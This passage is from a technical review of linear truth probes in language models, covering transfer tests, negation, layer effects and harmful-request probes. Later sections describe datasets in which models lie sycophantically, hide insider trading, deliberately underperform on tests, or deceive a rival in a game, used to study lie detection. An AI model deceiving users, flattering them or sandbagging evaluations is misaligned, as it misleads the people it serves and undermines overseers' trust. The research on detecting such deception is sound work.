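| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

In the first two rows, the probes recover between 92% and 98% of the headroom, which is good evidence that they detect more than wording. However, the floor in the first row was almost certain to be at chance, because number comparisons and translations share hardly any words and a text classifier can't apply what it learns from one to the other.

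In the third row, the wording does carry over from the training set to the test set. A statement in the "larger than" set is true exactly when its first number is the larger one, whereas the same order makes a statement in the "smaller than" set false. A classifier trained on the first set may learn to compare the numbers and ignore the word between them, since that word never varied in training. It then gets every statement in the second set wrong.

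An accuracy of 0.00 therefore means that the text classifier's cue still separates true statements from false ones perfectly, but with the sign reversed. Because there are only two possible answers and the classifier is always wrong, the 13B probe, which is wrong about 93% of the statements, agrees with the classifier on that 93%. Although it was trained to detect truth, this probe mostly detects whether the first number is larger. Marks and Tegmark had found the same thing by plotting the 13B model's activations, in which the two number sets separated in opposite directions.

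In the 70B model, true and false statements in both number sets separated in a common direction, yet the probe trained on "larger than" scored only 0.55 on "smaller than". The probe may have picked up two equally strong features, truth and the order of the numbers. These would cancel on "smaller than", as in the earlier example of truth combined with tone. Training on both sets prevents this because number order alone no longer predicts the label.

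The last row has a different explanation, since the text classifier had no general rule to learn from the cities. The boosted trees had memorised some pairs of city and country. The negated set repeats every pair with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so the memorised answers were wrong. The linear classifier had memorised little and stayed near chance at 0.47.

The 70B probe's 0.37 is close to the floor, but the cause is probably different. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent a close association between a city and its country, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe that detects this association uses geographical knowledge but still fails when a statement contains "not".

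Garg doesn't calculate U when the floor is well below chance, where it would overstate the probe's success. With a floor of 0.00, the 70B probe's score of 0.55 on "smaller than" would count as recovering 55% of the headroom, although that score is barely better than guessing.

### Requests that are harmful and requests that sound harmful

Another study from October 2026, Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, shows how much a probe's advantage over methods that use only the text can depend on who wrote the test. Companies use probes to detect harmful requests, but Cheng Wang and colleagues had found that word counts worked equally well. Tsatsos repeated the comparison on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests. For example, "kill" might refer to a Python process in a safe prompt and to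 a person in its unsafe counterpart.

On prompt types held out from training, the best text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 and the probes between 0.88 and 0.93. Tsatsos then tested the same kinds of classifier, again trained on XSTest, on prompts from a separate benchmark, OR-Bench. It contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier fell to 0.64, and most of the probes fell further. Applying Garg's formula to these scores, with a ceiling of 1, gives:

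| Model | Probe, XSTest | Probe, OR-Bench | Headroom recovered, XSTest | Headroom recovered, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 55% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 66% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 63% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 75% | 56% |

The OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process and may contain errors, so even a perfect probe might score below 1 and the figures in the last column may be too low. The drop is still large. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

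The model seems to derive the appearance of harm from the whole request. If it depended only on particular words, the text classifier would have come closer to the probes on XSTest. Truth probes could similarly misclassify plausible falsehoods, as these probes misclassify harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Typos, odd word order and lost knowledge

If truth probes detect how familiar a statement is to the model, they should get worse as statements become less familiar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of the film character Yoda, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They trained new probes on each altered dataset, unlike in a transfer test, so a low score means that even a probe fitted to the altered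 statements could not reliably separate true from false using the model's activations.

They measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For one family of models with public training data, text with higher perplexity tended to have fewer matching phrases in that data.

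In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 before any changes. The score fell as perplexity rose, for both linear probes and small neural networks. The same happened in other datasets and in nearly all the other models. The paper summarises each decline as a standardised slope. With a single predictor, such a slope cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, but the paper reports one of −5.3, so it must use some other scaling. The slopes are therefore safer for comparing conditions than for judging the size of the effect.

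The decline has two possible explanations. The probes may have relied on a confound, that true statements look more like the training text, and typos destroy that difference. Or the model may fail to recognise a city's misspelled name and so fail to retrieve the facts it has stored about the city, which in Garg's terms lowers the ceiling. Some changes may lower the ceiling for any reader, since five typos can make a short sentence ambiguous and a machine translation can be wrong.

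In a result that seems to bear on this, Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on exam questions the model had answered correctly. The scores were higher throughout but declined about as steeply (slopes of −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions, with the neural-network probe). So the decline doesn't come from facts the model never learned. However, the model had answered the questions in their original wording, and it could still have failed to recall the facts once the wording changed. A better test would keep only the altered questions that it still answers correctly.

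The models' own judgements suggest that they lost access to the knowledge. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether a statement was correct, its answers deteriorated faster than the linear probe's score (slopes of −0.64 and −0.43). If only the confound had disappeared and the knowledge had remained available, the answers should have deteriorated more slowly. This isn't conclusive, because a model may also rely on familiarity when it answers.

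Two of the alterations fit the pattern poorly. Translation lowered the scores without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as perplexity measures it, can't be the whole cause. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' scores, which Haller and colleagues take as evidence that the representations are robust to negation. But their probes were fitted to negated statements. A probe that only detects the association between a city and its country would also keep its score, because it would learn from those statements that a close association means "false".

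### What a text-only classifier cannot detect

A wording floor rules out cues that a simple classifier can learn from the labelled statements. It says nothing about cues that the model has to compute, and the most obvious of these is the probability of the text. To see how much this matters, suppose that log probabilities follow bell curves with the same spread for true and false statements. If truth and log probability have a correlation of r, a classifier that calls the more probable half of the statements true has an accuracy of

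Φ(r / √(1 − r²))

With Marks and Tegmark's correlations and Garg's floors, this gives:

| Dataset | Wording floor | Correlation of truth with log probability | Accuracy from probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | −0.63 | 0.21 |
| Translations | 0.65 | 0.95 | Above 0.99 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | −0.89 | 0.03 |

A probe that detected only probability could therefore score about 0.95 on cities and would seem to recover 91% of the headroom. The wording floor is low because a classifier without geographic information can't detect that Baghdad is more likely to appear with Iraq than with China. The language model captures this difference, and would do so even if it represented only which words go together.

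But probability doesn't explain the best transfer results. In the number comparisons, it is almost unrelated to truth, so tracking it would not have helped a probe trained on them. On negated translations, a probe that labels probable statements as true would get about 3% right, whereas the probes trained on cities and negated cities got 96% and 99%.

A probe could also be tracking a property other than truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe or what is easy to verify, since nobody disputes which country Baghdad is in or whether 81 exceeds 64. Separating truth from common belief would require statements that most people get wrong. Even a good text-only classifier can't help with this.

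The same blind spot affects transfer from truth to sentiment. Suppose the true statements in a training set tend to be positive, like the one about vaccines saving lives in the worked example. A text classifier would learn that "saved" goes with "true". Film reviews seldom contain "saved", so its score on them would be near 0.5. The model's activations may still place "saved" close to "superb" and "moving" along a sentiment direction, and a probe trained on those statements would then transfer well. A researcher who relied on the transfer floor would conclude that truth and sentiment overlap in the model, when the tone of the training statements caused the transfer. A better check is to run a separate sentiment classifier on those statements and see whether its scores predict which are true.

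## Truth probes moved to new topics, negated sentences and tasks

Researchers disagree about whether language models have a general truth direction, one that separates true statements from false ones whatever their topic or wording. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues list published results on both sides. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies' labels mark, which layer they probe and which models they use.

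### Probes that fail on the word "not"

In an early sceptical paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an existing truth probe, a small neural network, for Meta's LLaMA-30B. They trained it on statements about every subject but one, with subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested it on the subject left out. Accuracy was between 69% and 97%, so the probes worked fairly well on new topics.

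They then negated some of the scientific facts, giving statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% on the original facts to 37–41% on the negated ones. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right only when it had misclassified the original fact, which is 17–19% of the time. The tested probes did better than this but still misclassified most of the negated facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%.

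Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that only coincides with truth in the training data. They argue that this is hard to avoid, because researchers can only label statements whose truth nobody disputes. Among such statements, truth coincides with common belief and ease of checking, as it does in Marks and Tegmark's statements. In the probes' training data, it also coincides with "true and contains no negation". More varied training data would rule out some of these alternatives but not all.

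Their other objection is that a probe's output may not be what the model believes, because the probe could extract the truth from activations in a way that the model never uses. Similarly, an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market could make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they wouldn't be what he believes.

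Contrast-consistent search, which was used without labels in the film-review experiments, did no better. Its accuracy on pairs of facts and their negations was between 50% and 57%. The last-layer probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to recognise negation instead of truth. Subtracting each group's mean is meant to prevent this, but these probes had a hidden layer, and a nonlinear classifier can tell two groups apart even when their means are equal.

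### Two directions for truth

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of this failure that leaves room for a general truth direction. In their account, true and false statements separate along two directions. One responds to whether the statement is true. The other also separates true from false, but its sign flips when the statement contains a negation:

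| Statement | True? | General truth direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | + | − |
| Paris is not in France. | No | − | + |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can therefore use either direction, just as the probe trained on "larger than" could use either truth or the order of the numbers.

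The "polarity-sensitive" direction marks whether the unnegated claim is true, since the last column is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". This resembles the association between city and country that Marks and Tegmark suspected. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three directions at right angles to one another in a Llama 2 model, one for the truth of the statement, one for the truth of the unnegated claim, and one for whether the sentence contains a negation.

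A little algebra shows when a probe will rank negated sentences backwards. Let g be the shift in activations due to the truth of the statement and p the shift due to the truth of the unnegated claim. The differences between the mean activations of true and false sentences are then

affirmative sentences: t_A = g + p

negated sentences: t_N = g − p

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences has the direction t_A. Its ranking of negated sentences depends on the sign of

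t_A·t_N = |g|² − |p|²

If g is longer than p, the probe ranks the statements correctly. If p is longer, it reverses the ranking, and if they are equally long, it scores at chance. Adding t_A and t_N cancels p and leaves the general direction.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured these quantities in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.95 on the negated statements. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If these two vectors are equally long, p is about 1.6 times as long as g.

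This changes how to read the LLaMA-30B result, because a probe that fails on negated statements may have found the wrong direction in a model that also has the right one. Bürger and colleagues report that a linear classifier detected a model's lies in 52 realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy, so in at least some settings a truth probe can work well on more than simple factual sentences.

### Reversed in early layers, correct in later ones

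Most of these studies probe one or a few layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities and tested them on the negated versions.

From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones, but in the middle layers it separated true from false well. Testing only affirmative sentences would not have shown which layers reversed the ranking on negated ones.

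Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of the two directions:

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.10 | About 0.38 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |
| 16 | Larger | Smaller |

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction picture as showing the model partway through a transition in its processing. The model first computes whether the city and the country belong together, and applies the "not" some layers later. This order makes sense because the second step uses the result of the first.

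They describe this slightly differently, writing that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. But every sentence in the negated test set contains "not", so a probe that detected only polarity would score 0.5 there. A probe would score near 0 only if it detected whether the unnegated claim is true.

### Negation in larger models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, give a different explanation for the failures on negation, which they suspected came from the models and not the probes. For each of six topics (animals, cities, chemical elements, inventors, Spanish translations and general facts), they trained probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated ones. The four types of probe ranged from difference of means to a neural network.

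| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the type of probe hardly mattered. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation, and that simple probes can find the truth direction when it exists.

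The counts look more impressive than they are, because transfer counted as successful whenever the AUROC was above 0.5, so even a score of 0.55 would qualify. For difference of means, the algebra above shows that this criterion tests whether g is longer than p at the chosen layer. Six out of six therefore means that the general direction g was longer than p on every topic, though p could still be nearly as long.

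The choice of layer matters here too. Bao and colleagues picked one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For the two Llama-3.1-8B models, this was layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong. We might expect probes taken in the middle of a transition between the directions to succeed on only some topics, and these succeeded on four out of six. For Llama-2-7B, the separation peaked clearly on only one topic, Spanish translations, so the chosen layer may have been a poor one for the rest. Probes from a later layer might have done better in the smaller models.

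Other results also make model size alone an unconvincing explanation. Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on statements about cities did much worse on the negated statements in Llama 2 70B than in the 13B model. Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer to negated city statements at later layers in all four of their models, including the smallest, Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters.

Bao and colleagues checked that their probes were not creating the truth direction themselves. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

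### "And", "or" and questions

The next test used statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements ranked both kinds better than chance on every topic, but they did better with "and" than with "or" on animals, elements and translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

These scores don't show that the model applies the logical operator, because a probe that only counts the true parts of a joined statement would rank "and" and "or" statements perfectly when each type is tested separately. True "and" statements have two true parts and false ones have at most one, while true "or" statements have at least one and false ones have none. The probe would make errors only on a test that mixed the two types, because a statement with one true part is true with "or" and false with "and".

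Bao and colleagues also moved the probes from statements to question answering, as the 2024 study did with questions about film reviews. They used datasets including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For MMLU, they paired each question with its correct answer and an incorrect one. Probes trained on simple statements were generally better at ranking the correct answers above the incorrect ones than probes trained on MMLU itself. The scores barely changed when the prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers, so the probes seem to measure whether the last answer is correct, with the rest of the prompt serving as context.

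Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it kept 93% of the correct answers but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones, so it gives some information about the model's own mistakes but is a weak filter.

### Whether a statement is true and whether the model got it right

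Unlike the other tests, TriviaQA labels the model's own answers, so the labels depend on what the model knows. A better model would get more positive labels on the same questions, whereas a statement such as "Baghdad is in China" is false for every model.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) used only this second type of label. Three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) answered questions from seven datasets, and another language model judged the answers. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset to predict which answers were correct, then tested it on the other six. Probes transferred well among the three datasets that mostly test recall of general facts. Probes trained on biology questions or on either of two sets of mathematics problems mostly failed on other datasets, and probes from other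 tasks failed on them.

The failure of probes to transfer between trivia and mathematics is weaker evidence against a general truth direction than the paper's title suggests, because a probe can predict the labels by detecting how hard a question is. When a model answers each question once, it mostly gets hard questions wrong and easy ones right. A trivia question may be hard because it concerns an obscure person, and a mathematics problem because it has many steps. Probes that detect these two kinds of difficulty would not transfer, even if the model represented truth in the same way in both tasks. The cities data does not allow this shortcut, because every city appears in one true and one false statement, so the difficulty of placing a city gives no clue to the label.

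To find the cause of the poor transfer, Azizian and colleagues compared the probe directions. The two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had directions with a cosine above 0.7, but most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. They describe those pairs as nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and in the worked example it still gave a transfer score of 0.76. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Pairs of tasks with more similar directions did transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59, so the plain cosine explained about a third of the variation in transfer.

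### What sparse probes show

To see which entries each probe relied on, Azizian and colleagues trained a second set of probes that use as few entries as possible. The training objective adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ|wᵢ|

Penalizing the absolute values of a probe's weights pulls them towards zero equally strongly whatever their size, so any weight that contributes too little to the predictions becomes exactly zero. The more common penalty uses squared weights, and its pull fades as a weight shrinks, so weights become small but not zero. The entries with nonzero weights are called the probe's support. Restricting the probes to fewer entries did not make them less accurate.

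The supports overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, but by more than 30% for the general-knowledge tasks that transferred well to one another. Azizian and colleagues take the small overlaps as further evidence that each task has its own truth direction.

Supports can also overlap little because entries of the activation are correlated. Suppose entries 1 and 2 always rise and fall together. A sparse probe needs only one of them, so one probe may keep entry 1 and another entry 2. Their supports then have nothing in common, even if both probes rank every text in the same way. Activations contain many correlated entries, so some of the disagreement between supports is probably arbitrary. The 15% should therefore be compared with the overlap between two sparse probes trained on separate halves of one dataset. If that overlap were also low, the 15% would be weak evidence of a difference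 between the probes.

Two further experiments combined several tasks in training. A probe trained on six tasks still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained directly on the seventh, and so did the best weighted sum of six separate probes, one for each task. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small networks and a component that chooses among them, did no better than the linear probe, which is good evidence that the poor transfer isn't caused by the probe being too simple.

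A probe trained on all seven tasks, however, performed almost as well as the task-specific probes, and adding the seven separate probes together worked about equally well. Azizian and colleagues took this as a sign that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere when added. But directions that point the same way don't interfere. If all seven probes were identical, their sum would point in the same direction and work just as well.

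On tasks left out of training, the probes accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. With a stricter way of setting the threshold, they accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the correct ones.

### Counting cities and checking sums

Transfer can also fail when the labels mark the truth of given statements. Besides negation, Poulis and colleagues tested statements that take several steps to check:

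| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Two facts | It is the case both that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

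At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts, pairs of facts and counts over two cities, but poorly on longer lists. Training on counts over two cities didn't help much. The resulting probe scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on such lists scored 0.82. Measured by the signal-to-noise ratio from the worked example, the two-city probe recovered about a fifth of the available signal. The difficulty starts with lists of three, probably because the model can check two cities one by one without counting.

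The 0.82 shows that the activations contain information about whether a count is right, and that a probe trained on simpler statements misses most of it. The result for the three-operation sums is less clear, because even probes trained on them did poorly. The model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, in which case there is no truth value to find. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could do the sums when asked. Harder statements are also longer, which could affect transfer.

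Asking the model to answer a question about a statement also changes the probe directions. When the statement stood between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those for the bare statement. When the question stayed but "Answer:" was removed, the directions were similar again. The answer cue therefore seems to matter more than the request to judge correctness. The model also prepares its reply at this cue, so probes there may partly detect what it is about to say.

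### One change at a time in medicine

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in topic, style and source at once. The medical study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to vary these separately. Its main material was 500 questions from MedQA, a US exam collection, each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote all of them as textbook prose, as a patient would put it, as clinical notes and in colloquial language. Probes trained and tested on textbook prose had a mean AUROC of 0.775 across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The mean drops were:

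| What changed | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Style of writing | 0.10 |
| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The study concludes that the truth direction is largely robust to specialty and style but partly tied to the dataset. A change of specialty lowered the probe's performance only slightly, as did the change of subject in LLaMA-30B. The evidence that the direction is robust to style is weaker, because a drop of 0.10 removes about a third of the probe's margin over chance. The size of that drop also depends on the rule for choosing the layer. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 under different rules, which overlaps with the drop on MMLU-medical.

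Answer length complicates the comparison further. Claude tended to write longer correct answers than wrong ones, so word count alone had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten questions, compared with 0.52 on MedMCQA's original questions. A probe that relied partly on length would keep that advantage in every style and lose it on MedMCQA, which is the pattern in the table. The study's defense is that the inputs for every condition were built by the same procedure, but the main MedMCQA test used the original wording.

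Probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers averaged 0.65. Compared with that score, there is no drop on MMLU-medical, and the drop on MedMCQA is only about 0.09. The comparison is rough because the probes were trained differently, but it suggests that the effect of a new exam collection is much smaller than 0.21. The study also put 100 MedMCQA questions into MedQA's format, and the score stayed at 0.56. This rules out question format as the cause, but not answer length, because the wording of the answers didn't change.

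Negation caused errors here too. The probe assigned a probability of 0.000 to the correct answer "Bromocriptine is not likely to be the causative agent". The researchers classified 32 of the probe's most confident errors in Llama-3-8B by hand, and seven were correct negated statements that the probe had rejected. This agrees with the other studies but adds little, because nobody counted how many negated statements the probe judged correctly.

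### Labels, layers and model size

| Study | What the labels mark | Where in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Truth of given statements | Last nine of 60 layers | 69–97% accuracy on new topics, 37–41% on negated facts |
| Bao and colleagues | Mostly truth of given statements | One layer, about a third of the way through or slightly later | Better than chance on negations for 0 to 6 topics of 6 |
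| Poulis and colleagues | Truth of given statements | Every layer | AUROC near 0 on negations in early layers, high in later ones |
| Azizian and colleagues | Correctness of the model's own answers | Three quarters of the way through and last layer | Good transfer between general-knowledge tasks, poor for biology and mathematics |

Differences in labels probably explain most of the conflict between Azizian and colleagues and the more optimistic studies. Both they and Poulis and colleagues probed the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B about three quarters of the way through its layers. Poulis and colleagues trained on given statements, and their probe for one-operation sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained on the model's own answers, and their mathematics probes mostly failed on factual questions. The comparison isn't clean, because Azizian and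 colleagues used word problems instead of one-operation sums. A researcher could settle the question by training two probes on the same set of questions, one for whether a given answer is true and one for whether the model's own answer is correct.

The choice of layer explains most of the conflicting results on negation in recent models, where the same probe method gives opposite rankings at layer 7 and layer 16. It doesn't explain the failure in LLaMA-30B, because those probes came from the end of the network. LLaMA-30B dates from early 2023 and may never have developed a strong general truth direction, as Bao and colleagues would predict. Its last layers may also be poorly suited to truth probes, since they mainly prepare the next word.

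Model size has the least support of the three. The comparison by Bao and colleagues mixes two generations of Llama models and probes only one layer of each, so a model that does better might only process "not" in an earlier layer. Probing every layer of all eight models would separate these explanations.

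## Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Differences in labels, layers and models explain part of the conflict over truth probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues offer another explanation. A model may have some truth directions that work for every kind of statement and others that work for only one or a few kinds. A probe could then transfer well to one dataset and fail on another, and both results would be correct. They tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, using transfer scores, erasure experiments and steering.

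### Statements, flattery and requests for falsehoods

| Dataset | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional truth | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical truth | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical truth | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional truth | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical truth | "I told the jury the correct information", with the reply "This is not wrong." |
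| Sycophantic lying | The model answers (A) when asked neutrally, but (D) when the user prefers (D). |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Told to play a dishonest person, the assistant states that Paris is the capital of France. |

For the first four types, Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated true claims and then false versions of them, about 1,200 claims per type. The ethical examples are 4,000 short descriptions of actions from the ETHICS benchmark.

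The sycophancy set uses science and mathematics questions from MMLU. The model first answered each question without context, then answered it again after a user with an invented biography, such as being a physics professor at Stanford, stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the example counts as a lie. In the honest examples, the user prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both classes, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution, with genuine agreements making up 29% of its honest examples.

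Ying and colleagues also used three existing datasets in which a model lies to play a role, to hide insider trading, or to deliberately do badly on a test.

### Which probes transferred

They trained logistic-regression probes on activations from layer 33, averaged over the assistant's reply:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
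| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | The two lying sets | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among all five truth types and also worked on some of the three older lying datasets. The scores among the truth types are slightly optimistic, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method that gave the best average transfer among those types. They did not tune these choices for the two lying sets.

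Negation may be another confound. Gemini made some claims false by adding "not" or "no", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly", so negative words are probably more common in the false claims of all four generated types. A probe that detected those words would transfer among the four. It would fail on the ethical examples if "This is not wrong" is true about as often as it is false, so the good transfer there suggests that the probes detect more than negation. Training a text-only classifier on one type and testing it on another would measure how much wording contributes to transfer, as Garg's transfer floors did for cities and numbers.

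### Truth and meeting expectations

When a user asks for a fact, a true reply also does what the user expects. The expectation-inverted prompt separates the two:

| Prompt | Reply | Meets the expectation? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please tell me a fact | True | Yes | Honest |
| Please tell me a fact | False | No | Lie |
| Pretend you're a dishonest person | True | No | Lie |
| Pretend you're a dishonest person | False | Yes | Honest |

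Suppose truth shifts the activations by a vector t, and meeting expectations shifts them by e. The average difference between honest replies and lies is then e + t for the ordinary prompt and e − t for the inverted one. If t and e are at right angles, the dot product of these two differences is |e|² − |t|². The same algebra explained the reversed scores on negated statements. A probe trained on the inverted set would score near 1 on ordinary statements if it had learned only expectation, and near 0 if it had learned only truth. The probe scored 0.28, so it seems to have learned a mixture in which truth, with its sign reversed, counts for more than expectation.

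A mixture would also explain why the truth probes score near chance on the inverted set, where their two components oppose each other. But the simple model isn't quite right, because with difference-of-means probes both transfer scores would have to fall on the same side of 0.5. Logistic regression or the averaging over datasets must also affect the scores.

A probe's score can reverse even when the model has neither lost nor hidden the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

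In a Gemma-2-9B model that always deceived rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still easy to read from them. Jayabahu acknowledges that the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and that it may read a copy of the value from the prompt.

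### Whether a sycophantic answer is a lie

The low transfer to sycophancy may have a different cause. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to agree with the user on only 8.5% of the questions, and it did so more often when its first answer was uncertain or wrong. The model may have been persuaded rather than lying, and if so, a good truth probe should not mark its new answers as false.

Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5. They got similar results when they kept only cases where the first answer was correct. Neither filter excludes persuasion, since a model can be fairly confident and still defer to an expert.

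*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better transfer. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on true and false statements scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in three models, and 0.61 in a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey explains the conflict by arguing that probes fitted to the full activations also learn task-specific features, while differences of means capture what the tasks share. But according to the appendix, the probes behind these scores were ordinary logistic regression on full activations, so the fitting method can't be the whole explanation.

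The labels are a more likely explanation. Pandey's prompts have the form "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?", and the positive label means that the user is wrong. The probe reads the activation before the model replies, so it has to detect a false claim by the user, which is very close to detecting a false statement. The sycophancy probes in the 70B model instead had to detect that the model's own answer differs from its earlier one.

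### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Ying and colleagues compared the probe directions using the covariance-weighted cosine, which equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test texts. A linear fit on this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The ordinary and weighted cosines can differ widely. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they appear nearly opposite. But the second entry is almost the same for every text and barely affects the scores. The weighted cosine is 0.83, and the probes rank most texts similarly. Most dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B behave like the second entry.

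In real activations, the low-variance dimensions are combinations of entries. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used only each entry's variance and ignored correlations between entries, the explained share fell from 98% to 44%.

They also proved why the relation is nearly a straight line. Let s be the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the test data, from which the worked example derived the AUROC. If the comparison probe is the best possible one for the test data and separates the classes very well, the similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both this function and the AUROC rise steeply at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other almost cancels the curvature:

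| s | Similarity | AUROC | Straight line with slope 1/√π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
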